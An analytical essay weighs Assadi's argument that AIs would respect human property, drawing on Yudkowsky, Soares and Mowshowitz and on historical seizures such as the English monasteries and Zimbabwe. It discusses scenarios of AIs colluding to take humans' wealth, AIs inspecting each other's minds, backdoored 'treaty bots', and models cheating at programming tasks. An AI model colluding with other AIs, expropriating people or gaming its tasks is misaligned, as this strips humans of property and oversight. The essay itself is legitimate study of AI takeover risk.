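The argument assumes that AIs have no better rule to switch to. Assadi considers three alternatives: one AI could own everything, a group of AIs with superhuman coordination could keep property for itself, or AIs could recognise only one another's property.

A single AI that could do everything alone would not need anyone else to trust that property is secure. Assadi concedes that his argument fails in this case, so he has to argue that the case is unlikely. The usual fear is that such an AI would emerge from a feedback loop in which AIs improve their own software and each improvement speeds up the next. Assadi relies on a model of this loop by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which the outcome depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles.

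Suppose that AIs do all the research and that software twice as efficient does twice as much research in a month. Progress then speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. If *r* is 2 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes about 8½ and the one after that takes 6. If doublings kept shortening like this, an unlimited number would fit into about three and a half years, unless something else got in the way. If *r* is ½, successive doublings take 12, 24 and 48 months.

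Assadi calls the available estimates of *r* extremely noisy and thinks it is about 50% likely that *r* has been above 1 in recent AI research. But that research also benefited from growing supplies of chips and data. During a software explosion there would be no time to build many more chips, and AIs would have to produce all new data themselves. An AI can discover new facts about chess through computation alone, but not new facts about geography. Allowing for this, he puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 5–10%.

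That is a personal judgement, not a result of the model, and much depends on it. In the interview, Assadi also gave the same range, 5–10%, for the risk of human extinction or a similar disaster if governments followed his advice. He thought the risk might be twice as high if they did not. Much of the remaining risk came from the possibility that one AI, or one well-coordinated society of AIs, would rapidly surpass everyone else, which property rights could not prevent.

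He expects a gradual transition instead, because AIs and humans have very different mixtures of skills. In his essay he noted that models could solve olympiad mathematics problems but still had trouble booking a flight. These particular gaps may close quickly, but his argument depends on the gaps closing at different times, so that AIs spend a long period working alongside humans and acquiring property under human law before they can do without human labour.

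AIs that could coordinate perfectly with each other might not need existing property law. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than humans do, but not perfectly, because they would still have private information and find it hard to commit to keeping promises. Sharing their code might not help much, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves. They could jointly build a "treaty bot" to enforce an agreement, but one side might hide a back door in it.

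Assadi also doubts that superior coordination is enough to make robbery worthwhile. Amazon has software and legal structures that a man selling ice cream on the beach may never understand, but it does not take his ice cream. They share a legal system, and the seller can use the simple parts of it even if he doesn't understand the complicated parts. Humans exclude animals from their property law, but Assadi attributes this to the animals' inability to understand an offer. The comparison with Amazon is less reassuring because Amazon is subject to courts and police that it does not control.

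AIs could still keep a property law that covers only AIs. Assadi argues that most ways of dividing the world into two sides do not lead to war, and that future disputes are as likely to be between mixed groups of humans and AIs as between humans and AIs. Denying AIs rights would make the line between them and humans more prominent, and he notes that slave revolts have ended in indiscriminate massacres of free people. This suggests that AIs with rights would be less likely to unite in a war against humans. But AIs that were already much stronger might not need a war. They would need only a rule that each of them expected the others to accept, and "AIs can own things and humans cannot" is a fairly simple rule.

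## The reply that the strong can keep property law for themselves

### Hume's powerless creatures

The idea that a strong group could have property law among its own members and owe none of it to the weak is much older than AI. David Hume described it in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined a rational species living among us, so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us suffer for what we did to it. He thought we would owe these creatures gentle treatment, but not justice. They could own nothing against our will, and our permission would be "the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

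This follows from Hume's view that people have rules of property because those rules are useful, which they are only under some conditions. Nobody would need them if goods were as plentiful as air, or if everyone cared about strangers as much as about themselves. Hume treated a rough equality of power as another condition for the rules to be useful. Two farmers of similar strength both gain from a rule against raiding, since each gives up the chance to raid and gets safety in return, but a farmer whose neighbour could never raid him gets nothing for holding back.

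Hume thought humans stood in this relation to animals. He also wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted them to imagine the same relation there, and to abandon justice and even humanity. But Hume saw that divisions among the strong can protect the weak. Men acting together had the force to keep women from owning anything, and in many nations did so, but women could often win over enough men to break up the alliance.

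In *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990), the philosopher Allen Buchanan rejected the premise about equal power. In his view, people can have rights because they are, for example, beings who can suffer or make plans, even if they can't contribute anything or retaliate. Most people would say that robbing a severely disabled man is unjust, not just unkind. This is a good answer about what the strong ought to do, but a misaligned AI might fully understand it and take the property anyway.

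Hume's argument has a different weakness as a prediction. He said that taking from the creatures would never inconvenience us. Assadi's case for AI property rights implies that it would, because other AIs would start to fear for their own property.

### One AI, or several that act as one

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would probably kill us all, do not expect AIs to have this fear. They reply to arguments of Assadi's kind on the book's website, in *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*

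Yudkowsky and Soares first question whether there will be several AIs to frighten. One AI might get so far ahead after a breakthrough that it controls the world. Or several might avoid wasteful competition by fusing their minds or building a joint successor that pursues a combination of their goals. Yudkowsky and Soares count any amount of machinery that does not seriously compete with itself as a single AI, so a million copies working towards the same end are one AI. They think it is hard to predict whether a single AI will emerge.

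A joint successor is a bigger problem for Assadi's argument than a lone AI that races ahead, because AIs could build a joint successor even if progress had been gradual. Suppose two AIs own 50 units each, and each spends 10 guarding against the other. If they built a successor that served both equally, each would have 50 units instead of 40. Each would therefore accept the plan even if it thought there was a 19% chance that the other would cheat it out of everything.

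In the AXRP interview, Assadi said he could not see the point of merging minds. The nearest thing today is averaging the weights of two models, which he thought nobody does for any purpose. Developers do sometimes average closely related versions of a model, but that is very different from combining two rivals with different goals. However, any AI that both sides trusted could serve as the successor, even if it was not a merger of the two.

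### Ants, pigs and the ice-cream seller

If several AIs remain, they can divide the world among themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two of them agreeing on what each owns and that neither will touch the other's things without a deal. The two don't need to recognise human ownership of most of the Earth if humans could not put up much of a fight. Similarly, human law never recognised dodos as owning property, and it protects pets and some ecosystems because people want it to.

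People often make this point by saying that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, rejects the usual explanation that ants have nothing we want and that we could take it if they did. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes. We don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay. AIs will be able to talk to us, so this obstacle will not exist. However, Grace expects humans to be less useful to AIs at some point than talking ants would be to us.

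Her argument explains why there is no trade with ants, but it doesn't show that talking ants would have property, because an ant that could understand an offer could also understand a threat. A homeowner who could talk to ants might well pay some of them in crumbs to clean his pipes. But he would tell the ones under the kitchen floor to leave, and he wouldn't have to pay them for the nest.

Filan offered animals as a harder example. They don't understand companies or contracts, but many understand, in some sense, not wanting to die, and humans kill them anyway. Assadi replied that animals don't reciprocate. They kill one another, and some kill people, so humans have no existing rule of peace to break. Filan answered that Assadi's own argument had not relied on this sort of reciprocity. In that argument, AIs would spare humans because they feared still stronger AIs, whatever humans did. By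 that reasoning, people who expect powerful AIs should stop killing pigs now, to set a good example.

Assadi said that most people have never thought about this, whereas AIs will know that they will have successors. He added that perhaps he should go back to being a vegetarian. But Filan's impression was that most people who work on AI risk are not vegetarians either. This is some evidence that fearing a more powerful successor does little to make people treat weaker creatures better. The evidence is weak because one person can hardly expect to change how AIs will treat him by giving up meat. An AI that owned a large part of the economy might expect its example to have more influence.

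Assadi's example of an ice-cream seller whom Amazon leaves alone is closer to the case of humans and AIs, since the seller can own things and make deals. Assadi told Filan that the example applies only when both parties started out in the same system of property. In that case, the simple parts of the law would be enough for humans to stay alive and even become rich.

Filan wondered whether AIs might discover a way of cooperating that is as far beyond trade as trade is beyond what ants can do. He thought it would be a crazy coincidence if humans already had every method of cooperating. Humans might be better off if there were many more to discover, because AIs that had mastered one would still have to worry about AIs that mastered the next.

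### When taking eggs is not theft

Even if AIs share a legal system with humans, they may not regard taking from humans as stealing. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an AI that takes human property to a man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn. Nobody who saw him would conclude that he was a thief and refuse to do business with him.

Whether an AI would get a bad reputation depends on what other AIs do. Suppose one AI in ten would rob other AIs if it could, and all of these also rob humans. The other nine are honest with AIs, but some of them may rob humans.

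| Share of honest AIs that rob humans | Chance that an AI seen robbing humans would also rob AIs |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 100% | 10% |

If honest AIs never take from humans, a single theft shows that an AI is dangerous. If all honest AIs take from humans, a theft is no evidence of danger, because the thief has the same 10% chance of being dangerous as any AI picked at random. Either custom could therefore last once established. An AI would have a good reason to respect human property if other AIs normally did, and much less reason if they didn't.

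The farmer has always been in the second kind of world, because hens have never owned their eggs. But humans already own a great deal, under laws that AIs would start out using. To get from the top row of the table to the bottom, some AIs would have to rob humans while doing so still looked suspicious. They could avoid suspicion by all starting at once, or by first changing the law so that the taking was no longer theft.

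### Reading each other's minds

AIs would have less use for reputations if they could find out directly whom to trust. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that they might inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves to be easier to read. This might be a lot of trouble, but it would make many new deals possible. Humans could not join in, because they lack the skill to design a trustworthy mind themselves and could not tell an honest proposal from one that would cheat them.

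If an AI can see that its partner would never rob an AI, it doesn't need to care what the partner did to humans, and it could ignore the right-hand column of the table.

Assadi doubted that AIs would be able to read minds this well, because neural networks are so hard to interpret. Filan pointed out that researchers can at least look at all of an AI's neurons and may have records of its training. Assadi agreed that researchers understand the insides of AIs better than neuroscientists understand brains. He also said he would like to simulate a potential business partner in a thousand situations to see whether that person would commit fraud.

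Assadi thought humans might be able to take part in this mind-reading, through emulations of their brains or perhaps models trained on human data. Filan expected it to be much cheaper for AIs. Assadi replied that a difference in cost might be a reason not to employ humans, but not enough reason to expropriate them. That seems right, but mind-reading could still let AIs rob humans without alarming one another, which would remove one reason not to expropriate them.

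How much AIs can rely on inspecting each other depends on how long the results stay accurate. An AI that is trustworthy today may want something else after its next upgrade. Guive Assadi argues in an essay that property rights will still constrain AIs if they have to predict each other's future behaviour from past behaviour. Other AIs would then have reason to distrust an AI that had helped to rob its former partners, however well it had passed inspection at the time.

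### A city owned by mice

Yudkowsky and Soares end with a thought experiment about a city where ordinary mice make all the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. By law the mice own most of the property, and the human residents must use it for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with almost all the power, because the arrangement is strange and nothing keeps it in place. They don't claim to know when this would happen or what government would follow.

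People sometimes look after property for owners who can't manage it. If a baby inherits a company, the adults who run it for her usually don't steal it. But every adult was once a baby, and many have children they hope to leave something to. People in the city have no similar reason to protect property owned by mice, since none of them expects to become a mouse.

The mice also own nearly everything. If they owned one barn, the humans might leave them in it for generations out of habit or affection. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (2026), likewise thinks the danger depends on how much humans own. He expects that AIs would at some point jointly take humans' wealth, while respecting one another's property, if humans were not losing it fast enough by other means. He thinks this has often happened to groups with a lot of wealth and little power.

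### What would keep humans outside

A property law for AIs alone would be easier to maintain if everyone could tell who was an AI. Mice are easy to tell from people, but a mixed economy would have many borderline cases. Suppose humans own 30% of every large company and AIs own the rest. Before cancelling the human shares, the AIs would have to decide what to do about shares owned by an emulated human brain, managed by an AI for a human family, or pledged by a human to an AI lender. In some of these cases an AI would lose money and so have a reason to object.

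The AIs would also need to be confident that they would not be the next to lose their property. Assadi answered that AIs who expect to become obsolete will oppose any rule that lets others rob the useless. But such an AI might still support a law that denies property only to humans, because that law could never apply to it.

This would protect the old AI only if the others didn't narrow the class of owners further. They would already have excluded one whole class and might exclude another, perhaps with a law that only AIs built after a certain date could own land. It is hard to say whether this fear would outweigh the gain from robbing humans. Weaker AIs should worry more when AIs differ more clearly in kind from one another.

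Finally, keeping property law for AIs alone requires checking whether each owner is a human or an AI. If humans receive 1% of all income, and the inspections needed to exclude them would use up 2%, AIs would do better to respect everyone's property rights. Cheap inspection would remove this obstacle, and the same tools might reassure AIs about each other's intentions. So as AIs get better at verification, humans can rely less on the difficulty of excluding them.

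### The dispute over who will own the galaxies

People argued about a large-scale version of this question in early 2026. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, had asked what would happen to inequality once machines could do all the work. They started from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns.

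Trammell and Patel think this was wrong about the past. Extra tools are of little use without extra workers, so when the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose. But if machines need no workers, extra machines will stay useful, and nothing will narrow the gap between fortunes. Without a heavy worldwide tax on capital, almost everything would eventually belong to people who were rich when the change came and kept saving, or to their heirs. When Patel shared the essay, he wrote of descendants of today's AI investors controlling all the galaxies.

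Trammell and Patel's argument was conditional. They assumed that human owners would keep their property but gave no reason to think AIs would respect it, and they made no claim about when such AI would arrive. They did argue that voters could keep control of the state after their work lost its value, because power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to make them. But they thought this would take some imagination and would not happen by default.

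Mowshowitz agreed that Trammell and Patel's conclusion followed from their stated premises, but objected to their unstated ones. They assumed that humans would survive, go on owning most capital, and make sensible decisions about it in a world of far cleverer minds. They also assumed that everyone would respect private property forever, even when it consisted of galaxies. He quotes Yudkowsky, who compared this to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea. The criticism is fair to Trammell and Patel but not to Assadi, who did give AIs a reason to respect human property.

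Mowshowitz also quotes Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, who described two levels of "cope". People at the first level believe that their labour will always be valuable. Those at the second see that this is naive, but believe that their shares in AI companies will always be valuable. In Mowshowitz's account, Kulveit expects humans' share of capital and their share of the capacity for violence both to fall to zero. Their threats would then stop working, and they would lose control of the state. Trammell and Patel hope that the power to destroy will save democracy, but it would not if Kulveit is right.

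The survival of property is one scenario among several, and it may be worth planning for even if it is not the most likely. If AIs are misaligned, share ownership will hardly matter. But developers already try to train AIs to follow written specifications. If they succeed, the specifications will probably require AIs to obey the law, which protects shareholders. Wealthy shareholders and governments would want to keep those protections, and a revolution might be as hard to organise as usual.

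This is a good reason to think about the scenario, but it doesn't make the scenario probable. Current models do not follow their specifications reliably (some cheat at programming tasks, for example), and the people who write the specifications may have their own plans. Suppose a powerful AI serves a company's chief executive, and the board votes to dismiss him. The board may be legally in the right, but it is hard to see who would make him leave.

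A further difficulty is that property law itself could change, even if everything goes well. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology writer Ben Thompson finds it odd to imagine AI with such fantastic abilities still under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. He also expects that if AI did bring abundance, people's own understanding of property would shift considerably. If the law changed to match, an AI trained to obey the law would obey the new version.

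### Losing property without a theft

The ice-cream seller probably has less to fear from robbery than from the town council. If the council auctions places on the beach, Amazon can outbid him, and he will still own his ice cream but have nowhere to sell it. Humans could similarly lose their property to AIs through lawful changes that leave every deed valid, much as English villagers lost rights over common land through acts of enclosure.

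Some of the loss might not require a change in the law. Mowshowitz, like Assadi, expects AIs that can own capital to end up with most of it. Suppose humans start with 90% of all capital and AIs with 10%, and all of it earns 20% a year. If humans spend half their returns and AIs reinvest everything, the AIs will catch up in about 25 years and own 90% after about 50. By then humans will be more than 100 times richer than when they started, and nobody will have taken anything from them. But if wealth brings political influence, humans will have lost most of their influence.

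Humans might also sign their property away. A far more intelligent party could write a contract that was legally binding and very bad for them. If they lost 2% of their wealth each year through deals they didn't understand, and their wealth did not otherwise grow, they would have 13% left after a century. Trammell and Patel assume that everyone will be able to buy the best AI investment advice their budget allows. That advice would help only if the adviser acted in the client's interest.

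Even an AI that did exactly what its owner asked could remove wealth from human hands. Suppose a philanthropist leaves her fortune to an AI-run foundation to advance science, and the foundation reinvests almost everything it earns. Trammell and Patel expect foundations and trusts like this to receive a growing share of all income. The AIs would be carrying out a human's wishes, but no living human would receive the money or decide how to use it.

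Taxation could work much faster. Suppose a woman owns a flat that could hold several hundred server racks and earn 50 units a year from them, and AIs have voted for a tax of 80% on what any space could earn in its best use. She owes 40 a year, but her savings bring in only 10, so she sells. The buyer will keep 10 a year after tax, so the flat sells for 200 at an interest rate of 5%. If she invests the 200, her income rises to 20, but any other flat that could hold the same servers now rents for 50.

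Without the tax, she could have stayed at home, or sold the flat for 1,000. The tax has in effect taken four-fifths of the flat's value, although she received the full market price. At a rate of 100%, its market price would have been zero.

AIs might still decide against such a tax. It would also hurt any AI that lived on its savings, and AIs might not all agree to it even if most of them would gain. Humans who owned shares in the AI economy would get richer as it grew. If the woman's income rose by 20% a year and her tax bill by only 5%, she could afford the bill after about ten years, but she could never afford it if land became so scarce that the bill grew as fast as her income.

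Trammell and Patel estimate that the owners of natural resources receive around 5% of world income, and think this share may stay low for a long time. They expect it to approach 100% eventually, when solar panels and robot factories fill the world. Landowners would then receive almost all income, and a land tax could take almost all of it.

Much depends on who gets the revenue. Trammell and Patel want governments to tax capital heavily and share the wealth among people. If the woman's government divided its land tax equally among residents, and she owned an average amount of land, her share would cover her tax. If AIs counted as residents and outnumbered humans by a thousand to one, she would get very little.

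AIs could also end private ownership of capital without wrecking their economy. Trammell and Patel observe that a state could own all the capital while AI entrepreneurs kept competing, experimenting and responding to prices. They suggest that the main reason to keep private property in an automated world would be to spread power widely among people. The collapse of production under war communism is therefore less relevant to AIs, which might be able to keep the incentives an economy needs without keeping human owners.

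Humans without property could still live well if whoever was in control wanted them to. Thompson doubts that it would matter who owned the robots if everyone could have whatever they wanted. Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax would be enough to keep everyone in great comfort, but he adds that if people have no leverage, this support is charity. People would depend on the gentle treatment that Hume thought we would owe his powerless creatures, and the AIs could withdraw it without breaking any property law.

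## Whether taking from one group makes other owners unsafe

When a government seizes property from one group, other owners may carry on as before or start moving their money abroad. Guive Assadi's case for thinking that AIs would leave human property alone depends on the second reaction. Assadi mentions the fear of being next, and also that even an owner whose property nobody touched would find little to buy, because others would stop working and investing.

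The six historical takings below provide some tests of this premise. They differ in how easily a bystander could tell that he was not a target.

| Case | What owners lost | Who the victims were |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1918–21 | Factories, private trade, part of the harvest | Almost everyone who owned or grew anything |
| English monasteries, 1530s | About a third of England's land | Religious houses |
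| Parliamentary enclosure, 1750–1830 | Small farms and rights to use common land | Mostly poorer villagers, with no sharp boundary |
| Nazi Germany, from 1933 | Jobs, firms and shares | People with at least one Jewish grandparent |
| Uganda, 1972 | Most of the country's businesses | People of Asian origin |
| Zimbabwe, from 2000 | Commercial farms | White farmers |

### Lost skills and spreading fear

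A seizure can damage an economy in two ways. The victims may take their skills with them, so that the new owners run the farms and factories badly. Or people who lost nothing may invest less because they expect to be next. Only the second effect supports Assadi's premise. If AIs robbed humans whose work had already lost its value, the economy would lose no useful skills, so any deterrent would have to come from other owners' fear of being next.

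The damage from worse management of seized firms is hard to tell apart from the damage from fear among other owners. Suppose a country has 100 firms worth 10 each, and the government seizes ten of them and drives out the owners. The new managers are worse, so each seized firm falls to 5, a total loss of 50. The other 90 owners now see a 5% chance of losing everything, so each of their firms falls to 9.5, a total loss of 45. The loss from fear is almost as large as the loss from bad management, but it is spread over 90 firms that each lose only 5% of their value.

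An economist who compares the seized firms with the others will find a gap of 4.5 per firm. Multiplying that by ten gives an estimate of 45 for the total damage, but the true figure is 95. Several of the best studies of historical takings make similar comparisons, because the untouched group helps rule out other explanations, such as a bad harvest that hit everyone. This method detects lost skills well but misses any fear that affects all owners equally.

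### Russia under War Communism

Economic historians agree with Assadi that the Russian economy collapsed under War Communism. In *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, Markevich and Harrison (2011) reconstructed Russia's national income from production records, including those for nine farm products and sixty industrial ones. Within fixed borders, national income was nearly a fifth below its 1913 level in 1917 and more than three-fifths below it by 1921, so it more than halved in those four years.

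Farming fell less than industry and transport, roughly as in Assadi's own figures. But food per head fell by more than half, and the government's brigades stripped the grain regions while harvests were shrinking. In the spring of 1919, the average worker in Petrograd lived on fewer than 1,600 calories a day.

These numbers are rough because Civil War records are poor, with the worst for 1918, and there are no usable figures for civilian services. Markevich and Harrison also corrected the grain statistics in a way that makes their estimates fairly pessimistic, so the true fall may have been somewhat smaller.

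It is much harder to say how much of the fall was due to confiscation and how much to the Civil War. Markevich and Harrison estimate that 13 million more people died between 1914 and 1923 than would have died in peacetime. Only about one in eight died on First World War battlefields, and famine, disease and the fighting of the Civil War period killed the rest. By 1920 the Red Army was using more than a tenth of what little the country produced.

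Harrison and Markevich (2010) wrote in a conference abstract for *Russia's Real National Income* that War Communism had performed worse than scholars previously thought. In the published article, they make the same claim about the Civil War. Both descriptions fit because the data cannot separate the effects of the policy from those of the war.

The Soviet government allowed a mixed economy from 1921, and by 1928 national income was almost 10% above its 1913 level, though still about 3% lower per head. Peace and private trade returned at about the same time, so we can't tell from the recovery how much each contributed.

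Even if confiscation caused most of the damage, it reached nearly all owners, so there were few who could have been frightened only by what happened to others. A peasant who sowed less because a brigade had taken last year's grain was reacting to his own loss.

### The English monasteries

The dissolution of the monasteries under Henry VIII is a much better test, because the victims were so easy to identify that a country squire could be quite sure he was not one of them. England and Wales had 825 monasteries, and before taking their property the king commissioned a survey that listed each of their assets and its annual income.

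The Crown soon sold most of what it had taken. Buyers presumably expected to keep the land, even though the king selling it had just confiscated it. At an interest rate of 5%, a field that brought in 5 a year would be worth 100 to a buyer who felt secure, but only about 50 to one who feared a 5% chance each year of losing it. Widespread fear should therefore have lowered land prices. The historian R. H. Tawney described the sales as a fire sale, but prices might instead have been low because so much land came up for sale at once.

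Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2015), in *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, studied the later effects of the seizure across about 15,000 parishes, the smallest units of local government. They compared parishes where monasteries had owned property with the rest, before and after the seizure. Tax records from four dates before the seizure suggest that the two groups had been developing in parallel.

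Afterwards, the former monastic parishes did better. They were 35% more likely to be home to gentry, a class of commercial farmers between the lords and the small farmers. Agriculture's share of employment was 15% lower. The parishes were also one percentage point more likely to have industrialised by the 1830s, compared with an average of 4%, and had more agricultural patents and higher crop yields.

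Heldring and colleagues explain this by the kind of land the monks had owned. The monasteries could not legally sell it, but permanent leases at fixed rents were 70% less common on it than on other land. So once the Crown had sold the land, it could pass to whoever would make the best use of it. Since the gain came from letting people buy and sell the land, the king could in principle have achieved the same gain by paying the monks for it.

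The study shows that a huge seizure need not ruin an economy in the long run. It is weaker evidence of how afraid landowners were at the time, because most of the outcomes it measures date from 1700 to 1838. It also compares monastic parishes with others under the same king, so if landowners everywhere had cut back their investment in 1540, both groups would have suffered alike and the comparison would have missed it.

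Fear did spread to one group, English Catholics, who later faced arbitrary expropriation, higher taxes and exclusion from Parliament and government jobs. According to Heldring and colleagues, case studies suggest that this treatment severely reduced their incentive to invest. Parishes with more Catholics were also less likely to have a textile mill, but this is only a correlation, and the taxes and exclusions may explain part of it.

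This gives some support to Assadi, because the victims grew from the monasteries to a whole religious minority. But Protestant landowners had much less reason to worry. If AIs expected any such spread to stop before it reached them, they would be in the Protestants' position.

### Parliamentary enclosure

Enclosure also took property from some people while leaving others more secure, but it was less obvious who belonged to which group. In many English villages, farmers owned strips of land scattered across large open fields. Local people could graze animals on the common land, cut turf for fuel or dig stone and clay. An enclosure act replaced this arrangement with compact private farms and abolished the common rights.

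The owners of roughly three-quarters of the land by value had to agree to enclosure, and they could then overrule the rest. Commissioners gave many people land in exchange for what they had lost, but informal rights were hard to prove, and some people got nothing for theirs. Surveys, fences and new roads also cost at least £12 an acre on average, so an owner of 20 acres might owe £240 at the time of enclosure, almost five years' income from such a farm.

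Some small owners probably had to sell. A Cato Institute brief cites research on Northamptonshire showing that the number of small landowners fell by 21% in parishes after enclosure but did not change in parishes that were not enclosed.

Karl Marx called enclosure robbery. Most scholars now think this is too strong, since they find little corruption and the commissioners seem to have taken the law seriously. But a villager who lost his grazing without payment suffered an expropriation, even if the commissioners followed the rules carefully.

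In *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024) measured how enclosure affected farming. Their main sample has about 3,641 parishes, of which 1,163 had enclosed by act of Parliament. They could not simply compare these with the rest, because many of the rest had already enclosed part of their land by private agreement. Those parishes had less to gain from an act and may already have had higher yields.

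The economists therefore looked for an element of luck. Committees of mostly local members of Parliament checked each enclosure bill against a long list of legal requirements, and bills from some areas were more likely to pass than bills from others. For each parish, the economists calculated how often petitions from nearby parishes with similar representation had succeeded, and used this to predict whether the parish itself would enclose.

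By this method, enclosure raised wheat yields by 45% in parishes whose enclosure depended on their luck in Parliament. Averaged over all parishes, the effect was 75–78% smaller, or about 10–11%. By the same method, enclosure also made land ownership more unequal. The Gini coefficient for land, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything, rose by 0.22, compared with an average of 0.74. In separate records of charity-owned land, rents rose by about a quarter.

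These estimates are still larger than some earlier ones. Heldring and colleagues describe a study of 231 farms by the economic historian Robert Allen, who found no significant difference in productivity. They argue that this and similar studies did not account for the parishes that had already enclosed privately.

Enclosure evidently did not deter the people who ended up with the land from investing in it. People in enclosed parishes filed more agricultural patents, improved their roads, and planted more soil-restoring crops. Large landowners had good reason to feel safe, because the voting rule usually let someone with more than a quarter of a parish block an enclosure he disliked. Each new enclosure act elsewhere might even have encouraged him to seek one for his own parish.

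Smallholders in open villages had more to worry about. If they expected to lose their strips within a few years, they might have stopped improving them. Their parishes would be in the comparison group, so lower yields there would make enclosure look better than it was. Some of the 45% gain attributed to enclosure might therefore be damage caused by the fear of it. There is no direct evidence that smallholders reacted this way.

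The higher yields came from reorganising the land, not from expropriation itself, and farmers would presumably have achieved much the same if the villagers had been paid in full. But the large landowners kept more of the gain by leaving some villagers unpaid, and other large landowners did not punish them for it.

### "Aryanisation" in Nazi Germany

The Nazis defined their victims by descent, so these included Christians with Jewish ancestors. Many of the early measures applied to anyone with one grandparent who had practised Judaism. Historians use the Nazi term "Aryanisation" for both the removal of Jewish managers from large companies and the forced sale or closure of Jewish-owned firms. Aryanisation was part of a persecution that ended in genocide. Of about 522,000 German Jews, around 304,000 emigrated before the Second World War, and the Nazis murdered most of the rest.

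In *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance*, Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger (2021) studied the loss of managers, using the names of senior managers at all 655 German companies listed on the Berlin Stock Exchange in 1932 and share prices from 1929 to 1943. People of Jewish origin held almost 16% of the senior positions in 1932, although Jews made up 0.8% of the population. By 1938 they held almost none.

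Of the 655 companies, 408 had at least one Jewish manager in 1932, and these companies lost 22% of their managers on average. After 1933, the typical company in this group had a share price about 10% lower, relative to companies that had employed no Jewish managers, and the gap was still there ten years later. Dividends fell by about 7.5%, and the yearly return on assets fell by 4.1 percentage points.

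This damage came from lost skills. Share prices fell significantly only where Jewish managers had made up a large share of the company's university graduates or of its links to other companies. Companies that lost more than 80% of their graduates lost nearly half their value. Companies whose Jewish managers had been less important in these ways did no worse than companies that had employed none. Huber and colleagues also found that losing managers hurt at least as much at 171 companies that the Nazis favoured, whose owners had little to fear from the government.

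The loss for all the listed companies together was about 1.8% of Germany's national product in 1933. That is a lot for a few hundred people, but tiny compared with the collapse in Russia. The figure is also based on the assumption that companies without Jewish managers lost nothing, which contradicts Assadi's premise.

Huber and colleagues tested that assumption by asking whether a company did worse when others in its region or industry had lost managers. The estimates were slightly negative but not statistically different from zero. This test would not detect a fear shared by owners all over Germany. Share prices rose overall after 1933, which does not suggest panic, but the recovery from the Depression and the growth in arms spending, from about 0.8 billion marks in 1932 to 30 billion in 1939, could have hidden a good deal of anxiety. The study also has prices for only January and July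 of each year, so it could miss a scare that passed within a few months.

More direct evidence comes from the share prices of companies that the public or the government regarded as Jewish. These prices hardly changed in 1933 and 1934, but after the Nuremberg racial laws of 1935 they fell by roughly an eighth relative to those of other companies. They reached their lowest point in 1939 and had fully recovered by 1943, after non-Jews had taken over the companies. Investors apparently thought the danger depended on who the owners were. If they had feared for property in general, replacing Jewish owners with non-Jewish ones would not have restored the prices.

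Assadi uses Nazi Germany to support the opposite conclusion. His example is Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor who at first supported Hitler and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He became a dissident when the regime turned on Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Assadi takes this to show that people who let one group lose its rights cannot count on other groups keeping theirs.

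Niemöller misjudged which groups would be persecuted, and he objected only once the persecution reached people he saw as his own. By then it was well under way. Fear of being next would protect humans only if AIs reacted earlier than he did, while the victims were still clearly outside their own group.

Assadi also attributes the Holocaust to an irrational ideology, which he thinks makes it a poor guide to how AIs would behave. This is a fair objection to using the case to predict whether AIs would rob humans, but it is less relevant here because the premise is about how other owners react to a robbery, whatever the robber's motive.

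### Uganda and Zimbabwe

Idi Amin expelled all of Uganda's Asians in 1972, and the economy declined during the rest of his rule. Huber and colleagues cite a BBC report that Asians had made up less than 1% of the population but owned 90% of businesses and paid 90% of tax revenue. The loss of their skills could completely hide any effect of fear among the remaining owners.

If those figures are even roughly right, some decline was likely however the remaining owners felt, because the people who had run nine out of ten businesses were gone. Even if every remaining owner had stopped investing, that would have affected only the other tenth of businesses. Amin's government was also violent towards Ugandans in general, so they had reasons to be afraid that had little to do with its treatment of the Asians.

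Zimbabwe is a better case for Assadi. From 2000 the government seized most of the country's white-owned commercial farms, usually without paying for the land. Farm output dropped, the economy shrank for most of the decade, and by 2008 the currency was almost worthless. Part of the decline again came from losing experienced farmers, and many of the new occupants lacked equipment and credit. Droughts and the government's printing of money also contributed.

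But other owners had good reason to be afraid. A bank that had lent against the title to a farm could no longer rely on selling the farm if the borrower defaulted, so it had reason to lend less to any farmer whose land might be taken next. The takings also moved beyond farmland. In 2007 parliament passed a law meant to give "indigenous" Zimbabweans, which mainly meant black citizens, at least 51% ownership of larger companies. A foreign mining company that had held back investment because of the farm seizures would have been right to do so.

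Even here, the new targets were mostly white or foreign owners, so the choice of targets still partly followed the original division between owners. The national figures do not show how much less black business owners invested because of the seizures, or whether inflation alone would have had the same effect.

### Seizures that never happened

The six cases are unrepresentative because in all of them the government went ahead. Suppose 20 rulers consider robbing a rich minority. Fifteen expect other owners to panic, so they leave the minority alone. The other five expect no trouble and rob it. A historian who studies only those five will find little panic and may conclude that the risk of panic protects nobody, even though it protected 15 of the 20 minorities.

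Assadi's thought experiment about Alaska concerns this invisible group. But when a government leaves a minority alone, it is hard to tell whether it feared the economic damage or did not want to rob anyone. Huber and colleagues mention several other governments that were not deterred from persecuting successful minorities. For example, more than 200,000 Huguenots, the French Protestants who included some of the country's wealthiest merchants, left France after religious persecution in 1685.

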